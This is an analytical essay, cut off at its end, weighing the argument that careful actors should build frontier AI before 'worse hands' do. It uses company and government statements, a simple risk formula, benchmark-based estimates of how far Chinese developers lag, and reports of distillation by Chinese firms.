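# Has the case for building frontier AI before "worse hands" do grown stronger or weaker since 2023?

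## The argument for building frontier AI before worse actors do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American, build these models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that leaders of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the chip designer Nvidia were among the executives who met President Trump in September 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the heads of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. The US and Chinese governments both have national plans for the technology.

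Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that the AI they are building could cause a catastrophe. One reason they give for building it anyway, which US officials also give, is that someone worse would otherwise build it first. The race rationale is the argument that a more careful or more democratic actor should therefore build frontier AI quickly, before less careful or less democratic actors ("worse hands") do.

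In this debate, compute means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. They rely on chips being physical goods that a government can count and withhold. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compared the difficulty to that of a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Lag is the time between a leader reaching some level of capability and a follower matching it, usually given in months. Lead is the same gap from the leader's side, meaning how long the leader could stop advancing before somebody matched it.

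### How companies and officials have made the case

Anthropic's version, published in March 2023, is more about research than rivalry. The company argued that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, and that some methods for making models safer work only on large ones. A lab that wants to study these problems and methods therefore needs large models of its own. Anthropic conceded that safety-minded research could speed up dangerous technology, but held that "excessive caution" must not leave the most careful labs working far behind the frontier. It wrote of competitive races between "corporations or nations" and did not mention China. Out of the same caution, it had kept the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research and began to deploy it once the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed.

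Anthropic states the argument more briefly in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on how its models should think and behave. The company calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than cede it to developers who care less about safety. The argument depends heavily on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless.

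OpenAI argued in more detail that AI development could not be stopped. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, the company wrote that it was neither possible nor desirable for society to halt AGI development forever. It named two ways the future could go badly wrong, a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence. That May, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave their reasons against a halt. They argued that the benefits are enormous, the cost of building superintelligence falls every year, and the number of builders keeps rising. Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

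The version about China became prominent in the replies to an open letter of March 2023. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reports his reply that a pause "will simply benefit China". In the same interview, Schmidt also said that concerns about the danger "could be understated" and worried about a race to the bottom.

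Two Pentagon officials made the same argument in May, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). John Sherman, the chief information officer, said that potential adversaries would not stop. Craig Martell, who ran the department's AI office, said that the United States would lose its leadership if it stood still for six months. The letter's organisers had already argued the opposite in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that six months was too short for others to catch up and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The dispute was partly about values and partly about how far behind the nearest foreign rival was, a factual question on which the two sides could hardly both be right.

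President Trump has made the case in much the same way for years. In 2024, he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that "if it's going to happen, we have to take the lead over China" on AI (Smith, 2025, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*). In July 2025, the White House opened *America's AI Action Plan* by declaring a race for "global dominance". In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, he also thought winning would help to address the risks.

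The government's position is a version of the race rationale only because of that last remark, which claims that winning makes the world safer. For Anthropic, a place at the frontier is a means to safety. Someone who wants national dominance for its own sake would want the lead even if Chinese developers were more careful than American ones, and evidence about safety would not change their mind.

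Technology companies also have a commercial interest in this argument. Transformer describes how they invoked competition with China to seek military contracts and to fight regulation, including SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. It also cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A self-serving argument can still be sound, so this history is only a reason to check the premises.

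### Three kinds of worse hands

The first fear is of authoritarian states, in practice mostly China. The worry is mainly that such a government might deliberately use a decisive advantage in AI to dominate other countries or make its rule permanent. It might also lose control of its AI, as any developer might.

Careless companies are a separate worry, and the one in Claude's constitution. Such a company may mean no harm but still test its models too little, secure them badly, or continue despite warning signs. It may well be American, in which case export controls would not address the problem, but an American law could.

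Building frontier AI first does not obviously protect against malicious individuals and groups, because they rely on models that others have built. A terrorist cell isn't going to train a frontier model, but it could steal one, download open weights, or misuse a commercial product. OpenAI's February 2023 essay listed "empowering malicious actors" among the possible downsides of its own deployments, which suggests that even a careful developer can contribute to this danger.

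Evidence about one of these groups may not apply to another. A finding that Chinese laboratories trail by a certain number of months, for example, does not show whether an American competitor is reckless. The groups also overlap, since a Chinese company can be careless without acting for the state, and a government can end up with a model stolen from a careful company. It is a mistake to show that one actor is close behind and a different actor is dangerous, then argue as if both were true of the same actor.

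### The five premises

Spelled out, the race rationale needs five claims, and it needs them to hold of the same actor:

1. Others will build frontier AI regardless of what the careful actor does.
2. They are close enough behind for this to matter.
3. Their hands are worse.
4. Being ahead prevents the harm.
5. No less dangerous means, such as law or agreement, would do.

OpenAI's argument that nobody can stop AGI development supports only a weak form of the claim that others will build it regardless. Even if nobody can halt development forever, it might still be possible to delay it by a year, and the 2023 letter asked for only six months. The claim would be stronger if rivals kept investing and improving after a leader held back, or after they lost access to chips. It would be weaker if rivals depended on the leader. They might copy its methods or rely on distillation, which means training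 one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of its abilities. Such rivals slow down when the leader does, so the leader has more time than the measured lag suggests. Transformer argues that Beijing's plans are mostly about spreading useful applications through the economy and hardly about AGI. If that is right, the claim that others will build AGI regardless is harder to defend for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies.

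How close rivals are to the frontier is the easiest part of the argument to measure. Researchers can compare release dates and test scores to estimate the lag, and count chips to judge whether it will last. A lag of a few months supports the premise, but one of several years undercuts it. Even a developer that matches a leader's last model may not be able to match its next one. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier. He thought that whether DeepSeek stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

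The premise that rivals are "worse hands" compares them with a careful actor, which has to be judged by how it behaves under the deadlines and competition of a race rather than by its policies. For companies, the relevant evidence includes published safety tests, how readily models help with dangerous requests, security against theft, and the record of incidents. The premise would be much weaker if the leaders' practice turned out no better than their rivals', or if it got worse under pressure. For states, the comparison is more political and depends on what a government would do with an overwhelming advantage and who could restrain it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he did not think China and other authoritarian countries "would use powerful AI very well". Many people would agree, but that is a judgement about intentions and institutions, which a safety test of a Chinese chatbot can neither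 confirm nor refute.

The claim that being ahead prevents the harm gets too little attention. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives electricity and cars as examples of technologies that nobody won. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country now has both. He thinks coming first with AI would matter much in only two situations. In the first, someone works out how to align AI and needs to reach the dangerous level before people who don't care about alignment. In the second, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and this recursive self-improvement suddenly speeds up progress so much that a six-month lead becomes insurmountable within a day. Otherwise, Alexander argues, a developer two years behind just has slightly worse AI. A sudden runaway would also leave nobody time to correct a misaligned system.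 He objects that people who consider AI too ordinary for alignment to matter still treat losing the race as momentous.

This is a good argument against careless talk of winning, but it leaves out a middle case. Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of them working on science, intelligence and the control of drone swarms. If that is roughly right, a lead of a year or two could shift the military balance without an overnight explosion. The premise would be stronger if a leader visibly used its lead for protection, by finishing safety work before the next model or building defences that others can use. If followers kept reaching each dangerous capability a few months later and nothing had changed in the meantime, the premise would be weaker.

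The argument also depends on how well the alternatives to building first would work. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Western developers "can all be brought under the same law", so each can know that the others are taking the same precautions. Between the United States and China he saw something like Hobbesian anarchy, in which treaties might make things ten per cent safer. He thought that ten per cent worth having, and said that a truly convincing demonstration of danger to civilisation might change the position. OpenAI was more hopeful in May 2023, when it proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested that leading developers might agree to cap how fast capabilities grow each year. The premise would be weaker if there were binding laws, working inspections or a deal that rivals kept, and stronger if promises were ignored and talks failed.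 Amodei also pointed out that a country can stay ahead by holding its adversary back as well as by speeding up. He favoured export controls because they widen the gap without reducing the time available for care.

### Why a closer rival cuts both ways

Chinese advances strengthen the race rationale in one respect. If the nearest rival were ten years behind, the careful actor could take its time and would not need to run risks to stay ahead.

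But a close race also makes it harder for the leader to use its lead for safety. Amodei gave the example of a two-year lead, with which the United States might spend six months making sure that its systems were safe and still be ahead. If the United States and China are level, taking those six months would put China ahead. The United States would then have to worry both that China's AI is unsafe and that China will use it to dominate, a dilemma Amodei described as one "where there are no options". A leader only a few weeks ahead can't use any of that time for caution without giving up first place. It also has less reason to expect that going faster will keep it ahead, since a rival that has closed most of the gap may well close the rest.

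So the argument is strongest when the rival is close enough to be a threat but far enough behind that developing AI faster would keep it from catching up.

### The comparison in symbols

Let *q* be the chance that a worse actor builds frontier AI first, *W* the chance of disaster if it does, and *B* the chance of disaster if the careful actor does. The overall chance of disaster is *q*·*W* + (1 − *q*)·*B*.

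*B* is the easiest to forget. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities that each race to haul a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy agents. The fact that other cities are hauling horses is no reason for a city to want the biggest one in its own square. Grace points out that people can be racing even when racing isn't in their interest.

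Racing changes two of the numbers. It lowers *q* from *q*₀ to *q*₁, because the careful actor is moving faster, and it raises *B* from *B*₀ to *B*₁, because a developer in a hurry has less time for checks. On the assumption that all disasters count alike, racing makes sense only if

*q*₁·*W* + (1 − *q*₁)·*B*₁ < *q*₀·*W* + (1 − *q*₀)·*B*₀

Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers below are invented. Take *B*₀ = 0.10 and *B*₁ = 0.15 in every row.

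| Invented case | *q*₀ | *q*₁ | *W* | Risk if racing | Risk if slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival much more dangerous | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rival somewhat more dangerous | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Rival far behind | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Rival that racing can't shake off | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

In the top row racing wins. Halve *W* and slowing wins, narrowly, even though the rival is still more dangerous than the careful actor in a hurry (0.2 against 0.15). It isn't enough, then, to show that the other side is worse. Rearranging the inequality shows how much worse it has to be:

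(*q*₀ − *q*₁)·(*W* − *B*₁) > (1 − *q*₀)·(*B*₁ − *B*₀)

The left side is the benefit of racing: the reduction in the worse actor's probability of coming first, multiplied by how much more dangerous that actor is than a careful actor in a hurry. The right side is the danger that hurry adds in cases where the careful actor would have come first anyway. With the *q* values in the top two rows, the two sides are equal when *W* is about 0.23.

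In the bottom two rows, the rival is still very dangerous, and only its distance behind the leader changes. When the rival is far behind, the careful actor would probably have won without hurrying. On these numbers, *W* would have to exceed 1 to justify racing, which is impossible. When the rival keeps pace whatever the leader does, racing raises *q* by only five percentage points but still worsens *B* by the full amount, so *W* would have to exceed 0.65.

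The formula makes the race rationale look stronger than it is in at least one way. It assumes the careful actor can choose *q*₁, but a rival that sees the leader accelerate may accelerate too. Then *q* hardly falls, and *W* rises along with *B* because both sides are cutting corners. The formula also allows only two courses of action. It leaves out laws or agreements that might lower *q* or *W* without raising *B*, and it treats slowing as a single course, though slowing can mean anything from a full halt to pacing, which is deliberately improving capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up.

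A stopping condition is any fact that reverses the inequality, so that the race rationale itself implies its holder should slow down or stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat treated the end of the German bomb threat as one when he left the Manhattan Project. Anthropic described another in 2023, writing that if it turned out nobody could control a system much more capable than people, its job would be to raise the alarm and help prevent the development of dangerous AI. In that case a careful builder would be about as likely to cause a disaster as a careless one, so *W* − *B*₁ would shrink towards zero and building first would gain nothing.

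## How far Chinese developers are behind

The case for building first assumes that rivals are close enough to matter, which for China depends on how many months behind its developers are. Estimates from 2026 range from about five weeks to ten months, even though they were often based on the same few models. Much of the variation comes from different definitions of "behind".

### What "behind" can mean

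Most published lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the best American model was no better than the current best Chinese one, which anyone can work out from test scores and release dates. A leader considering a pause needs to know how long Chinese developers will take to match the current best American model, and nobody can observe that in advance. The backward-looking lag can also miss a big jump by the leader, because it depends only on when American models passed the follower's current level, not on how far they have advanced since.

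A difference in score shows how much better one model does on a set of tests, but not how long the weaker model's developer will need to catch up. User-preference ratings record only which of two answers people prefer. All of these measures usually leave out models that companies have built but not released.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, ranks differently depending on the measure. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It came third, behind those two, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models).

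In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used that third place to estimate how far behind K3 was. K3's score fell between those of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old, so the blogger estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Using an index from the research group Epoch AI, the blogger estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

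Counting unreleased models widens the gap. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a model of that name since 24 February. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch's index at about 161, close to the 160 of Fable 5, which wasn't released to the public until June. If the February model was the same one, Anthropic had that level of capability for more than three months before outsiders could measure it in a public product. China may have hidden models too, as Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

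| How to measure Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Result |
|---|---|
| User votes on front-end coding | Ahead of every American model |
| Lag on the Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Lag on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Lag on FrontierMath | More than 7 months |
| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months from its announcement |

The last row is scaling01's projection. The lower figure comes from extending Moonshot's trend, and the higher one from extending the trend for Chinese models in general.

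### From test scores to months

A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because models soon go from failing almost all of it to passing almost all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI explains. The statistical model behind it gives each AI model a capability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. It predicts that

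expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has collected, so it can compare models that took different tests, and nobody has to set each test's difficulty by hand. The units mean little in themselves, but for a sense of scale, GPT-4 had about 126 points at its release in March 2023, and GPT-5 had 150 in August 2025. A highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field.

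Epoch AI gets from these scores to a Chinese lag as follows:

1. For each country, list the models that had the highest score of any from that country when they came out. Epoch drops the earliest on each side, since better models probably existed before its data begin in January 2023.
2. For each day, take the score of the best Chinese model so far.
3. Find the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The time since then is the lag for that day.
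4. Average over all the days.

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch's measure of the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears and then drops suddenly, so a figure from the week of a big Chinese release will be lower than one from the week before.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. In a reply to Abu Baker (2026), *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, a LessWrong commenter gave its score on Epoch's index as 162 and wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to exceed that, on 23 April, which makes the lag six months. The lag would be seven and a half months if counted from the American record holder that scored just below K3.1 Pro, which was probably GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March.

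Epoch AI's own data only partly confirm the comment. The figures published with its analysis running to late May 2026 give the same release date for GPT-5.5 Pro but a score of 159.35, which is below 162. The two numbers may still be compatible, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new results come in. OpenAI's o3, for instance, rose from about 144 points in Epoch's October 2025 data to 147 in its May 2026 data, and GPT-5.5 Pro could have risen in the same way. But if GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point above K3.1 Pro, Epoch's rule would count the two as equal and the lag would be shorter. Six months is a reasonable but imprecise estimate of the lag in this case.

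The estimated lag can change by months depending on what counts as a tie. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models for January to May 2026. To allow for statistical noise, it repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated all the scores. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, which gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag was six months.

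The average score gap over the same period was eight points. Epoch AI has also found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of eight points equals almost seven months of progress. The stricter rule therefore seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "caught up".

### The record since 2023

Chinese models were clearly behind the frontier in 2023. Yi-34B, released that November by the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 117 on Epoch's index, while GPT-4, released nearly eight months earlier, scored 126. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, which is the longest lag in Epoch's range.

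Open-weight models stayed closer to the frontier than Chinese ones on average, largely because of Meta. The gap was large at first. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives Meta's Llama 2 a composite score of 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But according to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch puts the average open-weight lag from January 2023 to October 2025 at about three months (3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3), and the Chinese lag over nearly the same period at seven. The difference is partly due to Llama and partly to the looser rule for ties. Since then the leading open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the two lags now measure nearly the same thing.

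On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this type of model 4.3 months earlier, in September 2024, with o1-preview, and R1 matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. The full version of o1 was better than R1 and had been out for only five weeks. Epoch's minimum of four months seems to correspond to the gap between o1-preview and R1.

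The lag grew again during the rest of 2025. OpenAI released o3 in April, and by December no Chinese model had passed it on Epoch's index, so the lag had reached about eight months. Users would hardly have noticed, because open and closed models had similar Arena ratings for nearly a year after R1, according to a comparison by the investor Tunguz. A clear difference in the ratings returned only with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5.

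Two strong Chinese models came out in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had been the first to pass five months earlier. The lag was less clear for DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, put the lag at about eight months.

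Kimi K3 then persuaded some observers that the lag had almost gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. In September, a Mozilla report put it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

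Chinese developers were quiet for about two months after K3, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships. 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese commentators began to ask whether their country's models were finished. K3.1 Pro then narrowed the gap between the best open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it also passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index.

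That closeness lasted a few weeks. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It was 93 days behind on a separate measure, the Progress Index. Dborin's *Prediction* had extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but that did not happen.

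The distance in points on Epoch's index looks rather different from the distance in months:

| Date | Chinese model | Best public American model at the time | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Yi-34B, 117.4 | GPT-4, 126.0 | 8.6 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1, 139.3 | o1, 142.7 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 155.5 | Fable 5, 160 | 4.5 |

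These scores come from different editions of the index, and K3's is scaling01's preliminary estimate, so a difference of a point or so means little. The gap can also change within days. It grew from 6.1 points to 7.8 when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after K2.6 came out.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of how estimates of the lag differ. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models that were two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated the lag at three to six months. CAISI ran nine benchmarks, including two with non-public questions, and found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

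| Benchmark | Are the questions public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Only partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro is nearly level on the public tests but falls far behind on the other two. One possible reason is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Another is targeting, where developers train on tasks that resemble a well-known test until the score goes up. Both can happen without cheating, and American developers have the same temptations. Some public tests are also too easy to separate the models, such as a mathematics competition where they all score about 96%.

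CAISI belongs to a government that wants to lead in AI, so its finding deserves some suspicion as well. But it took sensible precautions. It committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

The pattern also holds beyond one model. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, it sets a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first crosses each one to when an open model does. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

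The private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which may have helped its models. Developers of closed models may also have seen some of the ARC-AGI questions during testing. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a private benchmark that tests office work with thousands of files, although it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

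The measured gap also depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, and 24 of them were for vision or for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in many steps. The results included no test of long documents and little serious mathematics. K3.1 Pro scored almost the same as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line (65.7 against 66.4). But on a benchmark for senior engineers' judgement in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* series, it solved 16.7% of tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 45.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved only 16.1%, so the low score isn't simply a weakness of Chinese models. British and American government testers found K3's cyber ability significantly below the frontier.

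Percentages can mislead too. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3%, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the index's conclusion that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". A 3% gap could mean a lag of a week or a year, depending on how fast scores are rising. Percentages mean even less on chess-style rating scales, because the zero point is arbitrary. On AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 had 1,574 points and K3 had 1,543, a difference of 2%. By the usual chess formula, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would leave that win rate unchanged but reduce the 2% difference to about 1.2%.

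Release dates also distort the comparison, because some companies release a model at once while others hold it back for safety tests or commercial reasons. Those that wait look less advanced than they are. Epoch AI cites this difference in delays, along with weak results on private benchmarks, as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

The longer estimates deserve more weight than the shorter ones. The lowest figures come from the Intelligence Index, which gives more than half of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, or from tests that developers chose themselves. Private tests have faults that exaggerate the lag, but probably not by enough to make two months look like eight. A fair central estimate for late 2026 is that Chinese developers are about six months behind the best public American models, though three months and nine months are both plausible. They are probably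 further behind unreleased American models.

### Whether the lag has shrunk

Chinese developers' lag, measured in months, has shrunk since the spring of 2024 but has shown no clear trend since R1. They took 14 months to pass GPT-4. The lag was about four months when R1 came out in January 2025, eight at the end of that year, and somewhere between three and eight during 2026. Whether China appears to be catching up therefore depends on whether the comparison starts at GPT-4 or at R1.

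Chinese developers have caught up less in capability than in months. The frontier on Epoch's index has advanced almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so six months of progress in 2026 equals about a year at the earlier rate. Zvi made the same point about K3, writing that there are fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". The average gap on the index was eight points in early 2026, nearly as large as the gap between Yi-34B and GPT-4 in 2023.

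All this makes the second premise stronger than it was in 2023. The organisers of the pause letter argued then that six months was too short for others to catch up, and they were right about that. A six-month pause from March 2023 would have ended in September, about eight months before any Chinese model passed GPT-4, so Eric Schmidt's warning that a pause would simply benefit China was at best premature. By late 2026, a six-month pause would be about as long as the whole public lag, and the warning has to be taken seriously.

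The gap is easier to see when the "worse hands" are careless companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month after Anthropic released Fable 5, and the two models scored close to each other on the Intelligence Index. An American company that worries about its American competitors has a lead of weeks, if any.

Even so, Chinese developers who are six months behind might not catch up during a six-month American pause. The backward-looking lag measures how long ago American models passed the current Chinese level, but Chinese developers would have to close the gap at their own speed. scaling01 expected them to take eight to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, at a time when the backward-looking lag was about five months. Abu Baker argues that American companies could slow down for a month without risking their lead over China, and even the lowest estimates of the lag are slightly longer than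 that. If a pause lasted six months or more, the outcome would depend on how fast Chinese developers could keep improving with nobody ahead of them.

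## Whether rivals would keep advancing if the leaders slowed down

The race rationale depends on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless of what a careful developer does. This assumption treats rivals as independent, meaning they would improve at the same rate even with no one ahead of them. A dependent rival draws on the leader's work, so it slows down when the leader does, though perhaps not at once. Chinese developers are probably somewhere between independent and dependent.

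Since early 2025, rivals have stayed a few months behind the leaders, with no clear trend in the gap. This record alone can't show whether they would keep advancing if the leaders slowed down, because a rival could keep pace either by developing just as fast on its own or by being slower and copying the leaders.

### A simple model of copying

Suppose the leader gains *v* points a month on a capability index, and the rival is *G* points behind. Let *s* be the speed the rival could manage alone, and *k* the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. Then

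rival's speed = *s* + *k*·*G*

If *s* is lower than *v*, the gap grows at first. But a bigger gap leaves more to copy, so the rival speeds up until it matches the leader's pace. The gap then stays at (*v* − *s*)/*k*, and nobody can tell from the scores that the rival is copying.

The difference between the rivals appears when the leader stops. The numbers below are invented, but the leader's gain of 14 points a year is close to the real rate on Epoch AI's index. Both rivals start seven points behind, which is six months at the leader's pace. On its own, the dependent rival could gain only six points a year.

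| | Independent rival | Dependent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after the leader stops | Level | 1.7 points behind |
| Time needed to draw level | 6 months | About 9 months |
| Twelve months after the leader stops | 7 points ahead | 1.6 points ahead |
| Speed after drawing level | 14 points a year | 6 points a year |

The rival's dependence on the leader gives the leader only three extra months here, because the rival can keep copying existing work. Dependence matters more once there is nothing left to copy and the rival has to make its own advances with fewer resources. The model also assumes that the leader's best system stays on sale. A company that kept its newest systems to itself would prevent some of the copying even without slowing down.

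### Distillation and the evidence for it

The best-documented way of copying is distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate method in general, which leading companies use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but objects to competitors doing it without permission.

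Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

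In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest accusation so far. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They described a grey market of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. They also wrote that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but did not say how many months it saves.

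The agencies' advisory is careless in at least one place. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so only a later update of those models could have used it.

The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 is more plausible, but the timing limits how much Fable 5 can have contributed. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used it to refine a nearly finished model, but not to build one from the start.

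China rejects the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is a fair point about the technique, but it does not address the charge about fraudulent accounts. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

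### How many months distillation is worth

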